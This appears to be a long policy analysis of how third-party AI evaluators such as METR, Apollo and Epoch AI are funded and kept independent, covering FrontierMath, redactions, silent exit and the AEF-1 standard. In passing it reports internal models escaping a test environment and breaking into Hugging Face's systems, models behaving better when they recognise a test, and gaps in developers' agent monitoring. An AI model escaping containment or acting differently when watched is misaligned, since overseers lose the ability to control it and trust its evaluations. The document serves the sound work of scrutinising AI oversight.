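A widely read post by the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund METR through two foundations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. METR's public list of supporters names neither foundation, though the list is incomplete, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive denied that the shares went there. METR's stated rules exclude money from developers and their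 employees but don't mention donors who own shares in a developer.

### The case for fees

Apollo argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in larger and older industries. Fees grow with the amount of testing developers want, whereas a donor has no particular reason to give more when companies release models faster. Fees could also help evaluators recruit. Barnes wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

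In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Such a company can take investment as well as fees, so Apollo's rule against investments from developers matters more.

The ban on outcome-dependent pay removes the crudest incentive to please a client, but not the hope of another contract, which seems to have been enough to sway many of Gujarat's plant auditors. Apollo's published rules set no limit on how much of its income may come from one developer. If a single client provided half its revenue, Apollo could follow every rule and still have good reason to avoid a quarrel. However, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

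Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, has fewer protections. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's, and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. The amount Accenture earns from that partnership matters because a critical safety report could put that income at risk, as well as the evaluation fee. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

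### Public money and shared funds

Government institutes need neither fees nor donations. They can also work with classified information, which matters for tests involving weapons. In the United States and Britain, however, they have largely depended on developers being willing to provide models before release. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, described the European Union's AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced models, starting in August 2026.

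Governments can also pay others to evaluate AI systems. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes between evaluations developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties with grants, and by AI companies. One evaluator may have several kinds of funding. METR, for example, counts the UK institute among its donors and has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

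Developers have also contributed to grants. In late 2023, several developers and some philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million. Its grantees, which include SecureBio, won a competition that drew over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Competition and a mix of funders put some distance between a developer and the evaluator it helps to pay. But the fund's total is about a seventh of what METR raised in six months. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable to support the field and proposes that developers pay into a much more permanent pool.

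### What developers want from an evaluator

The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three uses of outside assessors: confirmation (checking the developer's own work), robustness (testing by independent methods) and supplementation (adding expertise or staff).

Confirming results can be demanding. The forum reports that reruns often uncover subtle problems, such as errors in the original test or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording. Assessors reviewing a test's methods might ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or just familiarity with microbiology. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its estimate of the worst a malicious user could do with the model. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to their comments and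 published its reasons for the suggestions it rejected.

The forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models close to one might also benefit from independent methods. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce experts, but the developer's own tests usually determine how close a model seems. A developer that underestimates its model would then order a lighter outside check than the model needs.

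Developers also want to decide when outside help is worthwhile. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's safety framework at 25% for outside replication of its tests. In the framework, OpenAI promises independent evaluation only if it considers that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party for an annual independent audit. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), this audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. That is different from testing each new model before release.

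The forum acknowledges that the field can't grow without a clear way to pay for it. Its list of unsolved problems includes sustainable funding and rules for sharing findings without revealing commercial secrets.

### How this differs from a drug trial

Once a drug is on the market, researchers can buy it and run a trial without the manufacturer's help. AI evaluators can likewise test a released model without the developer's help, and many of their tests cost far less to repeat than a drug trial. But the most useful time to find a dangerous ability is before release, when the developer controls every copy. Even after release, the public version usually refuses harmful requests, so outsiders may not be able to measure what the model could do without its safeguards.

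A drug also stays the same during and after its trial, whereas developers replace AI models within months. Apollo lists assessments of one OpenAI model in December 2025 and another in February 2026. A careful evaluation that took a year would describe a model few people still used. Evaluators may also test a near-final version that differs slightly from the one released.

Evaluators often get only days to test a model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its plans to fit and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The sponsor of a drug trial can distort it by choosing a short follow-up period, as critics said of the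 alcohol trial's cancer results. An AI developer can likewise distort any evaluation that must finish before its launch date by leaving too little time for it. Apollo's new agreement with OpenAI allows a team of six to work for four months, but Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks.

Unlike drugs, models may recognise a test and behave better during it. An OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR warned that the company was losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching. Evaluators may therefore need records of how a model behaves in ordinary use inside the company, which would make them more dependent on the developer.

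An AI developer's preferred result is less obvious than a drug company's. A drug company wants its drug to work and to be safe. A developer wants its model to seem safe, but evidence of alarming abilities also suggests a powerful product. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have profited from publicising somewhat frightening results, and that they can promote the findings they like by choosing what access to grant and which evaluations to feature in system cards. Most sponsored drug trials lean towards showing a benefit, but readers can't similarly assume that every sponsored AI evaluation leans towards reassurance.

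Few people have the skills to evaluate AI systems, and many of them have worked for developers. Barnes came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names a METR researcher who had just arrived from Anthropic. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its successful fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

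Paul Christiano's career shows how closely AI evaluators and developers are connected. Christiano worked at OpenAI, then founded the research centre where METR began, and later evaluated models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that he has joined its board, including the committee that oversees the company's safety practices. He is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR has disclosed that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a building with some of them.

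Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has also worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule excluding everyone with a past tie could leave nobody competent to do the testing. Apollo's recusal rule covers shares and other financial interests, which are easier to identify than friendships or the hope of a job. An evaluator who receives no fee and owns no shares may still expect to apply next year for a job at the developer, with a salary that a nonprofit would struggle to match.

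## Judging three AI evaluations that depended on developers

The published terms of three AI evaluations are detailed enough to examine each one stage by stage. The first is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. The second is a pilot in early 2026, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the third, METR then spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its assessment in November 2026.

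| Stage | FrontierMath | METR's four-company pilot | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems | Each company agreed to the subject by joining | Anthropic started the discussions |
| Choice of researchers | Epoch AI approached several funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI | Each company chose to work with METR and could leave | Anthropic invited METR |
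| Design | OpenAI contributed technical expertise | METR designed the process, with help from company staff | The agreed scope of interviews left out especially sensitive topics |
| Access to materials and data | OpenAI owns the problems and has most of the solutions | The companies supplied internal models and non-public information | Anthropic supplied internal data but held some back |
| Analysis | Epoch AI may test any model | METR did the analysis | METR drew its own conclusions, and two Anthropic researchers helped with data and analysis |
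| Writing | Epoch AI could not name OpenAI without permission | Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Publication | Epoch AI may publish scores but needs permission to share the problems | No company could block the public report, but any could withdraw beforehand without public notice | METR could publish its overall conclusions |

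Epoch AI could publish whatever scores it found, and METR wrote its own conclusions. A funding statement that mentioned only those freedoms would be true in all three cases but omit most of the information in the table.

### FrontierMath and its answer key

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

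The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as the funder. Epoch AI asked for this before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only in time for the launch of its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then updated its paper and announced the partnership, but still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about these arrangements.

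Epoch AI has admitted that it should have been more open. It defends the deal itself by saying that a benchmark of this size is expensive, that it had tried several possible funders, and that the buyer of commissioned work typically owns it. This is reasonable, and the contract explains why the first version of the paper did not name OpenAI. But the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. A mathematician who objected to helping such a company should have had the chance to refuse.

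What OpenAI did with the solutions matters more to anyone reading the scores. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, wrote in an online forum in January 2025 that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the material. There is no sign that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders can't check, and Epoch AI would struggle to enforce an unwritten promise.

A developer that promises not to train on the problems could still test several versions of a model on them and report the best score. Suppose ten versions can each solve 25% of problems like these. On 250 problems, chance gives each version's score a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 29% on average. The gain would be smaller if the versions tended to solve the same problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but doing it would not have broken its promise.

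The holdout set is a partial safeguard. OpenAI receives the set's 50 questions without the solutions, so Epoch AI can compare a model's score on them with its score on the rest. Epoch AI was still finalising the set when it published its explanation, so it was not ready for the o3 launch. With only 50 questions, a model whose true score is 25% on both sets could easily get measured scores that differ by 13 percentage points by chance. Epoch AI might therefore detect that a model had memorised the answers to the other questions, but not the four-point gain in the example above. A developer that has the holdout questions can also pay mathematicians to solve them, or train its models on similar mathematics.

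In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark to deal with errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338. Errors were almost as common in the 50 hardest problems (38%) as in the other 300 (43%).

Nothing suggests that OpenAI's funding caused the errors, and a test can be wrong without any influence from its sponsor. The limit on sharing may have made the errors harder to find, because outside mathematicians could not review the questions and answers without OpenAI's permission. But Epoch AI would probably have kept most of the problems private under any funder, since a developer could train its models on published ones.

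Epoch AI could also use the faulty problems as a rough check on OpenAI's promise, by comparing how OpenAI's models and their rivals answered them. A model that had learned a wrong answer from the key would be more likely to repeat it than a model that worked the problem out. A few matches would prove little, because a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem. But if OpenAI's models matched the wrong answers far more often than other companies' models did, that would be hard to explain innocently.

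Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a longer statement on conflicts of interest. Readers therefore see the conflict next to the scores. The conflict matters most when an OpenAI model beats a rival by a few points. OpenAI's access can't have inflated the score of a Google or Anthropic model, so the main concern with those scores is the quality of the problems. OpenAI has also commissioned further, harder problems, so Epoch AI has a continuing client to consider.

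### METR's pilot with four companies

METR takes no fees from developers, but it could not have run its pilot without their cooperation. Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

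METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve it. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its reports to developers for review and approval. OpenAI, for instance, reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted, including details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. The review may have kept little of importance from readers on that occasion, but OpenAI could have asked for more redactions.

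In the pilot, METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. This advance review is the least worrying of the terms, because a company without a right of approval can't keep raising objections until the evaluator gives up.

The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It also says that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these removals. Its assurance that nothing important is missing except where noted therefore depends on its own opinion of what is important.

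METR is unusually open about why it made these choices. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it writes that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions.

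Leaving out a weak claim is good practice if an evaluator holds praise and criticism to the same standard. If METR demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, its report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were true. METR does not discuss how it treated weak claims that flattered the companies. The lack of comparisons is a more obvious problem, because it makes it harder for readers to tell which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards and gives that company less reason to improve them.

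METR's assurance about its conclusions is somewhat credible, because METR volunteered facts that count against it. But the research on auditors suggests that people judge poorly how much a relationship has influenced them. The assurance is most credible for the broad conclusions, which rest on many pieces of evidence, and least credible for close decisions about wording or redactions, where METR has said that the relationships made a difference.

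One reader commented under the report that METR needs the companies more than they need its evaluation. That is probably right, but a company benefits from an outside assessment that people believe, and it loses that benefit if METR seems too deferential. METR's bargaining position may therefore improve as more people rely on its work.

### Silent exit

A company could leave the pilot for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. METR calls this "silent exit." Because METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, a company could find out what METR thought of it and then withdraw.

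Suppose METR assesses 100 companies and would reach a damning verdict on 10 of them. If half of those 10 withdraw, five of the 95 remaining assessments are damning, so readers see a rate of about 5% when the true rate is 10%. This can happen even if every published assessment is accurate and no company has asked METR to change a word. This is selective publication, as with the missing antidepressant trials, except that outsiders don't know how many assessments began.

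Keeping departures secret matters more than allowing them. Suppose five of the other 90 companies also leave, for harmless reasons such as a shortage of staff. If METR announced each departure, a reader who knew these rates would estimate a 50% chance that a departing company had a damning result, five times the rate for all companies. Many companies with awkward results would then prefer to stay. If departures are secret, readers can't tell a company that left from one that refused to join or that METR never invited.

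It is not publicly known whether any company left METR's pilot. Four large developers stayed, but their results are a poor guide to companies that did not take part, and four companies are too few to estimate any rate.

A company's option to leave can also influence an evaluation when the company stays. If METR had pushed one of the four companies too hard over a redaction, it could have lost a quarter of its participants just before publication. It would therefore have had good reason to give way on smaller points, even if no company mentioned leaving. Coca-Cola's right to end a study on 15 days' notice could have had the same effect on the researchers it funded.

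METR had a practical reason to offer silent exit. It was asking companies for more access than it had received in earlier outside evaluations, and the process had no established template. Without that option, some companies might have refused to take part, and the public would have learned nothing about them. Silent exit was a reasonable concession in a pilot, but it would be harder to defend in a routine assessment that customers or governments relied on.

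### Free conclusions and missing evidence

In the November assessment, METR was free to state its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it could see, including scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered the material too sensitive. Such caution has some basis, since in August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents, listed in its *Updates*, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

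METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. It thought Anthropic's own use of AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which the company could redact anything non-public. In return, according to METR's summary of the redactions (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it, which they did. The report also has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the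 information it had to remove.

Anthropic explained the redactions by saying that the missing details could help other AI developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

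The safety argument is stronger than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy, because the acceleration would spread if other developers copied the methods. But the argument also suits the company's commercial interests, and nobody can judge whether it applies to a particular passage without reading that passage. A company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing.

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it considers ideal. Much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to fit it together. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

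Dependence on the developer weakens some conclusions more than others. Readers can partly check METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is based on an index of test results that Anthropic compiles. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Both figures come from Anthropic's data, so neither independently confirms the other, but readers can at least see what METR measured.

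The share of the acceleration that came from AI is harder to check. METR put it at around 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had given them little thought and faster individuals do not make the whole company faster to the same degree. METR's decision not to simply repeat the most dramatic numbers it found inside the company counts in its favour.

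Of the three conclusions, the one about whether the acceleration will continue matters most for predicting what happens next, and it is the hardest for readers to check. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. METR has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. An outside expert who had seen the same material might have been more or less confident than METR.

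METR has sometimes told readers whether it agreed with Anthropic's redactions. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covered redactions. METR read the full text both times. In those cases Anthropic had redacted its own reports, whereas in November it redacted METR's. METR's November summary quotes Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, which doesn't show that METR either approved of them or objected to them.

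A newer agreement between the two organisations narrows what Anthropic may redact. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement. If the narrower list had applied to it, Anthropic might have had to leave in more of the evidence, depending on how broadly it read the exception for model architecture.

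### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models, and criticised them three times in 2026. These reviews are the best available evidence on whether METR will criticise a company it depends on for access.

| METR's review | What Anthropic had reported | METR's view of the report | Did METR accept the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | A very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | The evidence was inadequate | Yes, because of other evidence |
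| October 2026 | A low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment | Yes, as a best guess |
| November 2026 | How far AI was speeding up its research | The public version understated the acceleration | Not on the extent of the acceleration |

In the May review, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research by itself in key fields.

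METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it published two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one of the report with the expected changes. It recommends the original version to readers. Publishing both is useful because otherwise a developer could fix its mistakes after a private warning, and the public would never learn how good the first attempt was. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relies heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

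The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. In its October review, METR agreed with that estimate as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

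That last criticism depended on METR's access. So did the one in November, when METR compared the public risk report with a private version and other internal data and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A group working only from published documents would have depended less on Anthropic but could not have made that comparison.

So far, Anthropic does not seem to have punished METR for any of this. It opened its internal data to METR three months after the critical review in May, and announced the new access for six METR employees five days before the critical review in October. The makers of the heart drugs, by contrast, cancelled the cardiologist Robert Winkle's contracts. METR has also published unwelcome findings about OpenAI. In October 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's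 system for monitoring its own agents.

The reviews are weaker evidence about how METR would behave if more were at stake. In May and October, METR criticised Anthropic's arguments but accepted that the risk was low or very low. That conclusion may well have been right, but an evaluator willing to criticise a survey but unwilling to call a model too dangerous could have published the same two reviews.

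In November METR disagreed with Anthropic on substance, but it is not clear how unwelcome the finding was. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supported his case. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may have liked to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. The finding that its own public report had understated the acceleration must have been embarrassing, but less so than a finding that its models were unsafe.

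The reviews also cover only what Anthropic chose to write down and show to METR. A developer that publishes no detailed risk report gives an evaluator much less to criticise, so a reader who counted adverse reviews might rank the more open company below the more secretive one.

METR has not yet had to tell a developer that a model it is keen to sell is too dangerous to use, at least not in public. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could not have stopped METR from publishing such a conclusion, but it could have removed most of the evidence for it. Under the pilot's terms, a company could have left after reading its private report.

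## Which safeguards carry over to AI evaluation

Some safeguards from medical research and factory audits rely on conditions that AI evaluation may lack, such as months between writing a plan and seeing the results, or a law that requires the company to take part. A promise not to block publication needs only a contract, so it works as well for an AI model as for a drug. Preregistration has to change if evaluators receive the model only a week before its release. Random assignment of evaluators requires someone with the authority to impose it.

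### Terms that need only a contract

An evaluator's right to publish without approval can carry over to AI because it only requires the developer to agree to it in the contract. Developers evidently find this acceptable, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to it for the public report of METR's pilot. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released for outside assessors do require written approval, but that reflects bargaining power rather than anything specific to AI. Since a company could leave METR's pilot without an announcement, the contract should also let the evaluator disclose that an evaluation began and did not finish.

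A ban on outcome-dependent pay carries over just as easily. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures. Software companies often pay outside hackers a bounty for each flaw they find, which works well for finding flaws but poorly for judging how safe a system is overall.

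Recusing people with a stake in the developer can rule out some of an AI evaluator's best staff, because former developer employees often hold shares they cannot sell for some time, as Tech Policy Press points out. An organisation of five people might have nobody left to run a particular test. It should then decline the work, as a small accounting firm would.

Stage-by-stage disclosure takes a page of text. The main obstacle would be a contract like the one for FrontierMath, which stopped Epoch AI from naming its funder.

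### What AEF-1 requires and leaves open

AEF-1 is the closest thing the field has to a common set of terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published the standard and its checklist in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and RAND. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

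According to Adan and colleagues' summary of AEF-1, the evaluator must be able to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to repeat tests and explore, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The developer may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and people who hold direct equity in the developer, or whose immediate family does, may not take part in the evaluation.

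AEF-1 covers access to materials and data, which the usual no-input clause mostly leaves out. But it doesn't give anyone a right to that access. It only sets conditions for evaluations that take place, so a developer can turn away every evaluator without violating it.

Under AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules, evaluators report whether their staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The truthful answer is no for someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. Joe Bak-Coleman, the lead author of the study of undeclared ties in social media research, found in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment, and that METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's four-company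 pilot, which covered OpenAI, and the pilot's AEF-1 checklist does not show this.

METR does not seem to have hidden the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's evidence for them is METR's own account of its process. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers both cases. But the social media study suggests that people forget ties that nobody asks about specifically. AEF-1 could adopt the four-year window that *PNAS* uses and include a question about whether anyone on the evaluation has worked for, advised, or discussed a job with the developer or a direct competitor in that time.

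The standard is also too lenient about competitors. It does not expressly forbid a rival developer from controlling the evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held. Goodfire, one of the groups now working inside OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing in the announcements suggests Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, funding from a rival deserves as much scrutiny as funding from the developer, since a rival may gain if the evaluation goes badly.

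Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it does not address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Adding a question to the checklist would fix the first problem. No checklist could fix the second, so anyone who relies on AEF-1 should treat it as a test of one evaluation's terms, not of the evaluator's whole relationship with the developer.

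### Preregistration before the model arrives

SecureBio ended up with four days to test OpenAI's Astra model, too few to spend two on drafting and registering a plan. An evaluator with so little time can write most of the plan before it has the model, because a test of hacking ability changes little from one model to the next. The plan can set out the tasks, the scoring, the number of attempts and the score that would count as alarming.

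Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose that the evaluator record its questions, methods and the evidence it needs before testing begins, then document and justify every later change. Its report would separate planned tests from those added during the evaluation. Evaluators could then keep exploring, which they need to do with a system nobody fully understands, without presenting a chance finding as a prediction.

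A public plan creates a problem that drug trials don't have, because a developer could train its model on the tasks. The evaluator can avoid this by first publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the text. Nobody can work out the plan from the code, but once the evaluator releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed.

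Trial registries also reveal studies that were never published. An AI registry could do the same if evaluators filed a dated notice whenever they started work. To protect the developer's release plans, the registry would keep each notice private until the model was released, or for six months if it hadn't been released by then. Readers could then count the unpublished evaluations, which METR's pilot did not allow them to do.

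### Analysing logs that stay with the developer

An independent statistician in a drug trial receives a copy of the data. By contrast, much of the best evidence about AI risk consists of records of what models did inside the company, and developers will rarely let these records leave, so the evaluator has to examine them there.

METR and Redwood Research sent evaluators to OpenAI in July and August 2026, after internal models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the evaluators worked on site for six days. On-site access was evidently not enough. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

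The most important safeguard is that the evaluator, not the developer, chooses which records to examine. Suppose a developer holds a million records that its monitoring system did not flag. The evaluator reads 300 of them, drawn at random, and finds no misbehaviour. It can then be 95% confident that the rate of missed misbehaviour is below about 1%. That still allows for up to about 10,000 missed cases, but a larger sample would lower the limit. If the developer had picked the 300 records, the evaluator could not have set any limit.

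A contract can give the evaluator the right to draw its own samples, run its own code on the developer's machines and take away the totals. If the developer still refuses to allow this, Kalkar and colleagues sensibly propose that "insufficient evidence" should be an acceptable finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

### Keeping the test questions

Drug researchers need their own full copy of the data because the sponsor could otherwise withhold it. A holdout set gives an AI evaluator roughly the same protection by keeping test items from a developer who could misuse them.

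FrontierMath's holdout set of 50 questions was too small to reveal modest cheating. If a model's true scores were 29% on questions the developer had seen and 25% on unseen ones, each set would need roughly 900 questions to give the evaluator even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. Few evaluators have the resources to write 1,800 hard problems. A holdout set can reveal wholesale memorisation of answers, but to guard against anything subtler, the evaluator should keep the whole test private.

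An evaluator can only partly keep its questions secret from the developer if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the questions pass through them. The contract can forbid the developer to store the questions or train on them, and the evaluator can retire questions after important tests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes using confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps data private from the owner of the machine. The proposal is mainly meant to let evaluators study a model's internal signals without seeing its raw parameters, but the same hardware could in principle hide the evaluator's questions from the developer.

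### Redactions and what the conclusions rested on

A drug company's legitimate secrets, such as its manufacturing process, usually have little to do with whether the drug works. In METR's November assessment, however, the confidential information was itself the evidence. A list of protected topics would not have solved this problem, because the figures most useful for estimating Anthropic's acceleration might also have been the most useful to its rivals.

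A developer's right to redact an AI evaluation needs limits on what can be redacted and for how long. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. "Intellectual property" is broad enough to cover most of what Anthropic removed, so the time limit may matter more than the list of permitted grounds. "Time-limited" could mean that redactions expire, so that readers could check the evidence a year later, when it would be less useful to competitors. It could also mean only that the developer must finish redacting quickly, in which case the evidence could stay secret permanently. A contract should state whether the redactions themselves expire.

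The evaluator also needs to tell readers how much each conclusion depended on what the developer removed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators indicate whether redactions are material to their conclusions. A single statement for the whole report is not specific enough, because one conclusion may rest on published scores and another on a deleted chapter. The evaluator should write a line for each conclusion and include what it would have concluded from the published evidence alone. METR came close to this in May, when it told readers what it would have concluded from Anthropic's report alone.

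### Cooling-off periods in a small profession

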